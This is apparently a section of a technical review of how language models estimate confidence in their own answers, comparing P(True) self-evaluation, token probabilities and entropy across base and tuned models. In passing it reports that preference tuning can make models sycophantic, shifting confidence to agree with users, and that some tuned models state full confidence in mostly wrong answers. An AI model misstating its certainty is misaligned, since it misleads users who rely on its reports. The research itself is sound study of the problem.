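The loss was averaged over the tokens in each answer because a sum would grow with length, and harder programming problems tend to need longer programs. On TriviaQA, right answers usually had a lower loss than wrong ones. On HumanEval, the 52B model did poorly on all the problems where its answer had a high loss.

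They also measured how much a model's answers vary when it tries the same question again. The idea is that a model which knows the answer will keep repeating it, while one that doesn't will make up something different each time. They drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and estimated the entropy of the answer distribution,

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log P(A \mid Q)\bigr],$$

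which is zero if the answer is always the same and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. On TriviaQA, the questions that the 52B model got right had lower entropy on average. On HumanEval, lower entropy also went with a higher pass rate in the 52B model. But the AUROC of entropy on HumanEval fell as the models grew, because, as mentioned earlier, larger models often wrote many different correct programs.

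Such variety counts against a model because entropy has two parts. If $M$ is the meaning of an answer, for instance what a program does, then

$$H(A \mid Q) = H(M \mid Q) + \sum_m P(m \mid Q)\, H(A \mid m, Q).$$

The first term measures uncertainty about the answer itself, and the second measures variation in how the model expresses it. The second term is small for the name of a president but can be very large for a program, because two correct solutions can differ in variable names, loops and even the whole algorithm. A model that writes 64 different correct programs with equal probability has an entropy of $\log 64 \approx 4.2$, while one that writes the same wrong program every time has an entropy of zero. A method that treats low entropy as a sign of correctness would therefore score the second model higher.

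The labels Kadavath and colleagues used may have added to the problem. For this analysis, they counted a HumanEval problem as solved if ten attempts had a better than even chance of including a correct program. If the attempts are independent, this requires only $1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 6.7\%$ of programs to be correct. A problem can therefore count as solved even if the model writes wrong programs for it more than nine times in ten, and wrong programs are varied too.

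In a related method, Kadavath and colleagues put thirty sampled answers into one long prompt and measured the average loss over the whole text, which is low when the answers repeat each other. This method also got worse on HumanEval as the models grew.

One remedy, semantic entropy, is to group the samples by meaning and measure only the first term. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared it with plain entropy in two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the least confident, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. For outputs of one or two characters, grouping by meaning raised the ratio only from 0.62 to 0.64. For outputs of more than 210 characters,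 where wording can vary much more, it raised the ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. The tasks were question answering, translation and summarising, so the result does not show how well grouping works on code, where it is much harder to tell whether two programs do the same thing.

All these methods produce a ranking, not a probability of being right. Entropy also gives only one number per question, so it can identify a doubtful question but not the better of two answers to it. The 2022 paper tests entropy and loss on whole questions but P(True) on individual answers, so its results don't show which signal is best.

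### Later tests on other base models

Like the 2022 study, later experiments with open models found that raw P(True) values are badly calibrated when the prompt has no examples from the task. But in these experiments, P(True) was much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put the 2022 question to the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without solved examples, and compared P(True) with several scores based on token probabilities. One of the best was the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the part of its reply that contains the actual answer. The table gives the AUROC of P(True) and this score on trivia, maths and reading. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page, and Natural Questions consists of real Google searches.

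| Task | P(True), Mistral-7B | Lowest token probability, Mistral-7B | P(True), Llama-3-8B | Lowest token probability, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Maths problems | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA with the source text | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions with the source text | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

P(True) was close to chance on most of these tasks, including reading, even though the reading prompts contained the source text. This was partly because the proposed answers were full replies rather than short phrases. Using only the exact answer raised Llama-3-8B's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.67 on TriviaQA and from 0.53 to 0.63 on maths, but barely changed Mistral-7B's on either.

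Vashurin and colleagues also found that ranking outputs by P(True) was in most cases no better than ordering them at random on four question-answering tasks, including GSM8K and CoQA (a set of conversations about passages). When they pooled all their tasks and grouped the outputs by length, P(True)'s rejection ratio was below zero in every group, reaching −0.51 for outputs of 7 to 24 characters. A value that far below zero means that P(True) gave higher scores to worse outputs. Differences between tasks may explain some of this, because the pool mixed answers, translations and summaries. The probability of the whole output, which requires no second question, had rejection ratios between 0.26 and 0.71 in the same groups.

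*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested CodeGen2-16B, which had no instruction tuning, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. It used HumanEval, a similar set of short Python problems (MBPP), and a test in which the model completes one line in a real Python project. The table compares the AUROC of the normalised True/False score with that of the program's average token probability.

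| Model | Task | Correct | P(True) | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2-16B | HumanEval | 23% | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| CodeGen2-16B | MBPP | 29% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| CodeGen2-16B | Line completion | 29% | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Codex | HumanEval | 47% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Codex | MBPP | 62% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Codex | Line completion | 33% | 0.49 | 0.68 |

P(True) performed best only for CodeGen2 on MBPP. On HumanEval, CodeGen2's AUROC was 0.34, which means it tended to score its wrong programs higher than its correct ones. With 38 correct programs out of 164, chance would typically move the AUROC by about 0.05, which is too small to explain this result.

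Calibration was also poor. Normalising the True/False scores, which can only raise them, worsened CodeGen2's ECE on MBPP from 0.21 to 0.43 and improved Codex's from 0.50 to 0.43. CodeGen2's scores were therefore mostly too high, and Codex's mostly too low. Even after Spiess and colleagues fitted a correction on labelled programs from the same task, the normalised score's Brier score on HumanEval and MBPP was at most 4% better than that of a constant prediction. With Codex's average token probability, the improvement was 14% on HumanEval and 12% on MBPP.

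Vashurin and colleagues suggest their models were too small to recognise gaps in their knowledge. They describe the 2022 models as having at least 70 billion parameters, but the largest had 52 billion, and another had 12 billion, the same as Stable LM 2. Size probably matters, given the 2022 trends, but it can't be the whole explanation. Phalod tested Phi-2, a base model with under 3 billion parameters, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Its True/False score did better than the average likelihood of the answer, with a Brier score of 0.210 against 0.269 and an ECE of 0.080 against 0.134. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no systematic effect of size on ranking, though mostly in tuned models.

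Orgad and colleagues also found evidence that small models contain the relevant information. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, using answers of known correctness from the same task. On maths problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 in both base models, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 for P(True). The classifier had the advantage of labelled training data, but it could only use information already in the activations, which P(True) without examples did not extract.

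The missing examples may account for much of the difference from the 2022 results. Even the fixed prompt in Kadavath et al. contained six solved examples, while Orgad et al. and Spiess et al. gave the base models none. A base model that has never seen the format in use may choose between the two labels for reasons unrelated to the answer.

The studies also sampled answers differently. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so some of their wrong answers were ones to which the model had assigned low probability. Those should be fairly easy for the model to reject when it evaluates them. Orgad and colleagues and Spiess and colleagues took the model's most likely tokens instead, so their wrong answers were mistakes in the model's best attempt. None of these later studies gave twenty solved examples to a base model as large as 52 billion parameters, so they do not directly contradict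 the best results from 2022.

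## Why preference tuning distorts the probability of True

"True" and "False" are ordinary tokens, and a base model learns their probabilities as it learns any others. The pretraining loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in some kind of context a model gives "True" a probability of 0.8, although "True" follows only 60% of the time and "False" follows the rest of the time. Its average loss there is

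$$-0.6\log 0.8 - 0.4\log 0.2 \approx 0.78.$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.67, so training should already have made that change if the network can recognise such contexts. The same holds for any other mismatch. If the model gives "True" a probability $p$ and the real frequency is $q$, the slope of the average loss with respect to the log-odds is $p - q$. This slope is the calibration error, so it is zero only when $p = q$. Preference tuning replaces this loss with an objective that lacks this property.

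### The link between loss and calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from single tokens to whole answers. They sample many answers to a question $x$ and use a function $B$ to sort them into classes with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Let $k^*$ be the class to which the model gives the most probability, and let $c_x$ be that probability, which serves as the model's confidence. If $y$ is the reference answer, the model is calibrated when

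$$\Pr\bigl(B_x(y) = k^* \mid c_x = c\bigr) = c \quad \text{for all } c.$$

One simple way to alter such a model is to make every answer in its top class more or less likely, by an amount that depends only on its confidence. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer text $z$, the altered model is

$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c_x)\cdot \mathbb{1}[B_x(z) = k^*]\bigr),$$

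where $\tau$ can be any function from confidence to a number between −1 and 1. For instance, $\tau$ might be negative at 0.7 and zero everywhere else, which would lower the model's confidence only on questions where it was 0.7. According to the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its average loss:

$$\text{calibrated} \iff \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)] \ \text{ for every } \tau.$$

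The proof rests on a slope like the one above. If one scales $\tau$ by a small number $\varepsilon$, the loss at first changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c_x)\,(c_x - \mathbb{1}[B_x(y) = k^*])\bigr].$$

If the model's accuracy is 0.6 when its confidence is 0.7, a $\tau$ that is −1 at that confidence and zero elsewhere makes this rate negative, so the loss falls. If the model is calibrated, the rate is zero for every $\tau$, and larger changes can't lower the loss either because it is convex in $\varepsilon$.

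The theorem alone doesn't imply that any real model is calibrated. To reach that conclusion, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining has already made every improvement the network could easily learn, an assumption proved only in weaker forms. How easily a model can learn to correct its confidence depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, which requires an estimate of its confidence before it starts writing. That is plausible for capital cities but much less so for a maths problem that the model works out step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that base models are calibrated when they answer directly but can be miscalibrated when they reason first. They see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or training with verifiable rewards, though the theory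 doesn't rule it out. Supervised fine-tuning is different because it keeps the pretraining loss.

### Tests on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The maths questions came from GSM8K and a harder problem set, and the factual questions came from TriviaQA and the deliberately difficult SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five solved examples, and the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1.

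Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. By contrast, Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size. Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Reasoning before answering harmed calibration on maths, making base models underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, even when only a weak plurality of the 50 samples gave it. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems. A tuned model's miscalibration can therefore come partly from reasoning before it answers.

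To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers immediately, from the GSM8K question alone. The model was well calibrated where its add-on could do this. The add-ons failed mainly when the model would normally have reasoned before answering, and calibration errors were also large in those cases.

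The most useful comparison for preference tuning is between Mistral-7B, the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the SFT model after further training with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Since the SFT model already answers like an assistant, assistant style alone can't explain the difference. But this is a single 7B lineage, and the DPO stage introduced new training data as well as a new objective.

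### What it would take to extend this to P(True)

All these tests measure agreement among sampled answers. If a model gives the same answer in 45 of 50 attempts, its confidence is 0.9, and nobody asks it whether the answer is right. But the theorem holds for any way of sorting outputs into classes, so it also covers a True/False prompt in which each label is its own class. This case is easier in one respect, because the whole reply is a single token and the model doesn't need to plan ahead.

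The definition of calibration would have to be stricter, because Nakkiran and colleagues treat a P(True) of 0.2 as a confidence of 0.8 in "False" and group it with a P(True) of 0.8. Suppose answers scored 0.8 are right 90% of the time and answers scored 0.2 are right 30% of the time. The model's "True" verdicts are then right 90% of the time and its "False" verdicts 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the average is 80%, which matches the confidence of 0.8 perfectly even though both P(True) scores are off by 0.1. The paper also proves a version of the theorem for full calibration, which would detect these errors.

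The data are a bigger obstacle. The theorem requires the loss to be as low as possible on the kind of prompt used in the test. A P(True) prompt shows an answer the model has just produced, and the reference label is the correct verdict on that answer. Pretraining text may contain quizzes with answers marked true or false, but it contains hardly any verdicts on this model's mistakes. In their own setting, Nakkiran and colleagues likewise expect calibration only where the questions and the prompt resemble the pretraining data, and they name TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, as a likely exception.

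To extend the result to P(True), one would have to show that no simple relabelling of the scores lowers the loss on a model's own answers paired with correct verdicts. The experiments on base models suggest that a simple relabelling would lower the loss when the prompt has no examples from the task, since P(True) is then poorly calibrated. Adding twenty marked examples helps a lot, which may be partly because they make the prompt more like text in which correct verdicts follow answers.

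### Writing valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues connect a model's ability to write valid statements with its ability to recognise them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The recognition test is an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and errors picked uniformly at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If err is the rate at which the model writes errors and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which the judge gets the test wrong, then

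$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

A model thus writes errors at least about twice as often as a judge using its probabilities misclassifies statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of the model's own text that the judge accepts and the share of training text it accepts. It crudely measures calibration at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the steepness of the loss as the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled by a common factor, so pretraining should keep it small for the same reason as before.

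If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. Only one date is correct, so the threshold is 1/364, and the judge rejects every date because 1/365 falls just below it. The judge therefore misclassifies every valid statement but none of the errors, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.5$. Since it accepts nothing, $\delta = 0$. By the inequality, the error rate is at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is $364/365$, also 99.7%.

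The inequality also limits how bad the judge can be. A calibrated model that rarely writes errors must assign noticeably different probabilities to valid statements and random errors. P(True) has the harder task of catching the model's own likely errors, and it depends on the model expressing its judgement in a separate token. The result therefore supports the idea that such a model's probabilities contain information about validity, but not that asking "True or False?" will elicit that information.

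The inequality also implies that when the judge can't separate valid statements from errors, a model can avoid writing errors only if $\delta$ is large. A model that learns through tuning to reply "I don't know" to questions about obscure birthdays avoids errors this way, because it stops producing the kinds of dates that its training text contains. Reducing false statements therefore requires some departure from the pretraining distribution, and trying to reverse that departure would be a mistake.

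### What a reward does to a True/False choice

RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As a simplified case, suppose that the model's entire response is "True" or "False", with rewards $r_T$ and $r_F$. Let $p_0$ be the starting probability of "True", $p$ the new one and $b$ the weight of the penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. The objective is

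$$p\,r_T + (1-p)\,r_F - b\left[p\log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{r_T - r_F}{b}.$$

Preference tuning adds the reward gap divided by $b$ to the old log-odds. When $b$ is small, even slight preferences matter. For example, at $b = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 adds 2 to the log-odds. The equation also applies to DPO. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives DPO's implicit reward for a response as $b$ times the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its starting probability.

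If the reward gap is proportional to the log-odds before tuning, tuning multiplies the log-odds by a constant, which only sharpens the probabilities. With a constant of 2.5, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.97 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.03. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.5 restores both original scores exactly.

Rewarding correct verdicts has almost this effect. Suppose the starting model is calibrated and each correct verdict earns one point. If the model's score is $p_0$, "True" earns $p_0$ points on average and "False" earns $1 - p_0$, so the gap is $2p_0 - 1$. With $b = 1/3$, scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 become 0.73, 0.96 and 0.996. Dividing the log-odds by 2.5 brings them back to 0.60, 0.78 and 0.91, close to the original scores. A reward for being right can make a calibrated model overconfident because always choosing the likelier label earns the most points on average.

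The gap may instead be constant, for example because the reward model gives the word "True" a higher score regardless of the answer. Tuning then adds the same amount to every answer's log-odds. The table shows the effect of adding 2.

| Starting score | After sharpening by 2.5 | Sharpened score at temperature 2.5 | After a shift of +2 | Shifted score at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
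| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Temperature does not undo a shift in the log-odds. After temperature is applied, the answer that started at 0.2 ends up at 0.56, and no temperature could bring it below one half. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds would correct the shift, but finding that number requires answers already marked right or wrong. Both distortions turn 0.8 into 0.97, so a researcher has to look at the answers that the base model doubted to tell which one has occurred.

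Sharpening and shifting both preserve the ranking of answers within a task, so neither changes AUROC there. AUROC pooled across tasks can change if the shift differs between tasks. AUROC within a task can also change if the reward gap depends on the individual answer, for instance on its length or polish. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) allows for something similar in its theoretical analysis, where the scale linking a tuned model's margin to its correctness varies by sample.

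The calculation shows which distortions are possible, but not how large they would be in a real model. Ordinary RLHF rewards whole responses, few of which are True/False verdicts, so most of the change in P(True) is probably a side effect of training on other things. Training also stops well before the exact optimum.

### Signs of sharpening

The 2022 study of P(True) by Kadavath and colleagues includes one short experiment on RLHF, using a model they had tuned from one of their base models to be helpful and harmless. The model's calibration looked very poor, but dividing its log-probabilities by 2.5 largely repaired it on three different evaluations. Because the same constant worked on all three, the main problem seems to have been that RLHF sharpened the model's probabilities. Consistent with this, RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature on a separate measure of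 gender bias. But the model did not judge its own sampled answers in any of the three evaluations, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's calibration plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions with options A to D, ECE rose roughly tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074, though 0.074 is still small compared with the errors of P(True) on code. These questions also can't reveal a bias toward "True", because the model only chooses among letters.

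Much of the literature relies on these two results, though neither is about P(True). Leng et al. and Nakkiran et al. each cite both as evidence that RLHF harms calibration, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite GPT-4 for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even as accuracy improves.

### Reward models that favour confident answers

Leng and colleagues investigated whether reward models cause overconfidence in language models. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which one response is better than the other, and added a confidence score to each, such as "Confidence: 9". They chose the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad. When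 the better response had the low score and the worse response had the high one, the reward models rated the worse response higher far more often than without the scores.

In the equation above, this is a constant reward gap, and so a source of shift. The experiment used written confidence scores, though, rather than the probability of "True". Most reward models were also trained on few responses that end with a confidence score, so the unfamiliar format may partly explain their behaviour here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention sycophancy as another possible source of shift. RLHF can lead a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user, which means answering "True" if the user's message contains the proposed answer.

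The results show less clearly whether the bias reaches the tuned model. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their figures for Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the SFT model. Changes in accuracy explain the conflict. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE plus accuracy gives the average confidence. That sum rose in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points. PPO did make the model state higher confidence, but accuracy usually rose by more.

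The effect was much stronger when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, so that the biased reward model could score those statements directly. The table shows results for Llama3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | SFT | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
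| CommonsenseQA | PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.937 | 0.582 |
| CommonsenseQA | PPO with confidence requests | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.511 |
| GSM8K | SFT | 0.122 | 0.861 | 0.983 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K | PPO | 0.110 | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.502 |
| GSM8K | PPO with confidence requests | 0.105 | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

In the last row, accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and AUROC is exactly 0.5. The model must have given nearly every answer full confidence, although nine in ten were wrong. A shift in confidence normally doesn't change AUROC, but this scale stops at 10, and answers that all score 10 can't be ranked. P(True) can still rank answers near the top of its scale, since 0.99 and 0.999 are different scores.

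Leng and colleagues also changed the reward to see whether the problem would go away. In a variant called PPO-C, they remove the confidence statement before the reward model scores the response, then adjust the score:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward without the statement, $\bar r$ a running average of past rewards and $s$ the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence now pays only if the response is better than average. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell to 0.046, with an accuracy of 0.770. AUROC was 0.584, about the same as with SFT or ordinary PPO. Changing the reward mostly corrected the level of the model's confidence and did little to help it tell right answers from wrong ones.

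### Confidence when a program checks the answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still produces overconfidence, even though it has no reward model that could favour a confident tone. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tracked its confidence on competition problems from AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so they also measured calibration error using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

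Without a term to preserve variety, a policy can maximize reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, but it can earn the same reward by spreading its probability over several. The proposition that the best policy must collapse onto one response is therefore too strong. It works better as an explanation for questions that the model can't tell apart. Suppose that on such questions answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that matches these frequencies earns $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points on average. A model that always says A earns 0.6, but it assigns probability 1 to an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

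Ma and colleagues also show why adding a calibration term to the same reward tends to reduce accuracy. When confidence and correctness are correlated, an update that makes correct responses more likely also raises confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. They instead have the model state its confidence after its solution and reward the two parts separately. Across five maths benchmarks, the resulting model matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy and had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for Qwen3-8B before training. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on what the reward covers, and reinforcement learning itself doesn't make it inevitable.

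Some changes go beyond sharpening and shifting. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mix of maths problems. One learned from a stronger model's correct solutions (SFT), one used GRPO, and one wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on them (on-policy distillation). Before reasoning, they measured how concentrated each model's first-token probabilities were and checked whether this predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. After reasoning, they kept the 10% of solutions with the highest average token confidence and took the majority vote among those. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

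| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, the model was more confident in its first token on problems that it went on to fail than on those it solved. AUROC fell from 0.613 to 0.255 on MATH500, which has 500 problems, so the reversal wasn't an accident of a small test set. A change that kept the scores in the same order could not have lowered AUROC. Yet the same model's confidence after reasoning was the only one that clearly improved the vote. The first token of a solution is often part of a stock phrase, so its probability may reflect how the model usually begins more than how hard the problem is. P(True) is measured on a finished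 answer, which makes it more like confidence after reasoning, although Li and colleagues never asked their models the True/False question. All four models also derive from one that was already an assistant, so the comparison leaves out the step from base model to tuned model.

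## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied how tuning a base model into an assistant affects P(True). They tested six open models whose developers released both versions: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion), and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). Both versions received the same plain text, so only the weights differed. The researchers then ran the tuned version again inside its chat template.

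The models judged each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn, rather than their own answers. The table gives the results for P(True).

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with template | Brier, base | Brier, tuned | Brier, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.280 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.232 | 0.224 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.183 |
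| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.578 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.565 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.237 | 0.317 |
| Mean | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.256 | 0.297 |

Tuning made P(True) less well calibrated in all six models. The means overstate the typical change because Gemma 3 4B did much worse than the rest. Without it, mean ECE is 0.11 for the base models and 0.21 for the tuned models, with or without the template.

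The effect of the template itself is less clear. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the plain probability of the answer letter, the template raised ECE in every model, from a mean of 0.19 to 0.22 (the base models had 0.06). With P(True), it raised ECE in three models and lowered it in the other three. The template condition also presents each option as the model's own reply, which has a separate effect.

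The test set was probably small. Of the paper's 18 accuracy figures, 15 correspond exactly to a whole number of questions out of 285, which would be five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If so, chance could easily explain the 0.004 difference in Brier score between the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but it could hardly explain the rises in ECE, which range from 0.05 to 0.56.

### Against a constant guess

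On this test, a constant P(True) of 0.25 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Four of the six base models beat that Brier score, though Gemma 3 27B only just did. After tuning, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B still beat it on plain text. With the template, only Llama 3.1 70B did, by 0.005.

The base version of Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE in the table, but its Brier score of 0.1882 is slightly worse than the constant guess, so its scores must have barely distinguished right options from wrong ones. The rise in ECE from 0.02 to 0.58 after tuning therefore reflects little loss of ability. The practical change is still large, because the tuned model gives users misleading scores instead of useless but harmless ones.

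Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern. Its base version had a Brier score of 0.099, about half that of the constant guess, so it did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Tuning barely changed this score on plain text. The tuned model's ECE of 0.074 was also lower than that of three of the base models. With the template, however, the tuned model lost most of its advantage over the constant guess.

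The tuned Gemma models are an extreme case of overconfidence. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, ECE and the Brier score would both equal the share of wrong verdicts. The two measures are nearly equal in both tuned Gemma models, with and without the template, so most of their scores are probably close to 0 or 1. If so, Gemma 3 4B with the template got about 65% of its verdicts wrong. If it accepted every right option, it also accepted about 87% of the wrong ones. Answering "False" every time would have been wrong only 25% of the time.

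Sharpening alone probably doesn't explain this. The base model's scores averaged about 0.25, so most were probably below 0.5, and sharpening would have pushed those towards 0. Tuning seems to have shifted the model towards "True", and temperature scaling can't remove that shift.

### How much of the damage is repairable

Recalibration can remove only the reliability term $R$ of a Brier score, the average squared gap between score and accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, but their two measures together put a limit on what would remain. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so $R$ is at least $\text{ECE}^2$, and

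$$\text{Brier after perfect recalibration} \le \text{Brier} - \text{ECE}^2.$$

For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on plain text, this gives $0.2315 - 0.2796^2 \approx 0.153$. The model's raw scores did worse than a constant guess, but after recalibration they would do clearly better. The table gives this upper limit for every model. A dash means the limit is 0.1875 or higher, which is uninformative because relabelling every score as 0.25 already achieves 0.1875.

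| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.098 | 0.097 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.146 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.178 | 0.179 | – |

On plain text, the limit hardly changes in four of the six models. In those four, calibration error rises enough to account for all of the worsening in the Brier score. This would be expected if tuning mostly distorted the probabilities and left the order of the options unchanged, though an upper limit can't prove it. Qwen3 4B may also have lost some information.

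The template results are less reassuring, because the limit for Llama 3.1 70B rises from 0.097 to 0.170. Either the template made the model somewhat worse at distinguishing correct options from incorrect ones, or the model's calibration errors were very large on a minority of options, in which case ECE understates their effect. An AUROC for each condition would show which explanation is correct.

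### What judging all four options leaves out

Scoring every option has advantages for comparing two versions of a model. Both versions judge the same items, so a change in accuracy can't by itself affect the Brier score. A judge also can't achieve discrimination just by knowing which questions are hard, because each question has one right option and three wrong ones, and giving all four the same score wouldn't separate them.

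This test differs from ordinary self-evaluation because the model usually judges an answer it rejected rather than one it chose. The size of the calibration errors therefore doesn't carry over to normal use. Gemma 3 4B answered 58% of the questions correctly with the template. If it had judged only the options it picked, and had been certain that each was correct, its ECE would have been 0.42. Its ECE of 0.65 was possible only because three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A study of ordinary self-evaluation needs to test the model on its own mistakes.

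### Ranking a model's own answers

Orgad and colleagues compare the base and tuned versions of two older and smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each version wrote free-form answers to ten datasets, then judged its own answers using the 2022 True/False prompt with no solved examples. The datasets cover trivia, maths, reading, film roles, the sentiment of film reviews, whether one sentence follows from another, and what a pronoun refers to. The table gives the AUROC of P(True).

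| Task | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, tuned | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
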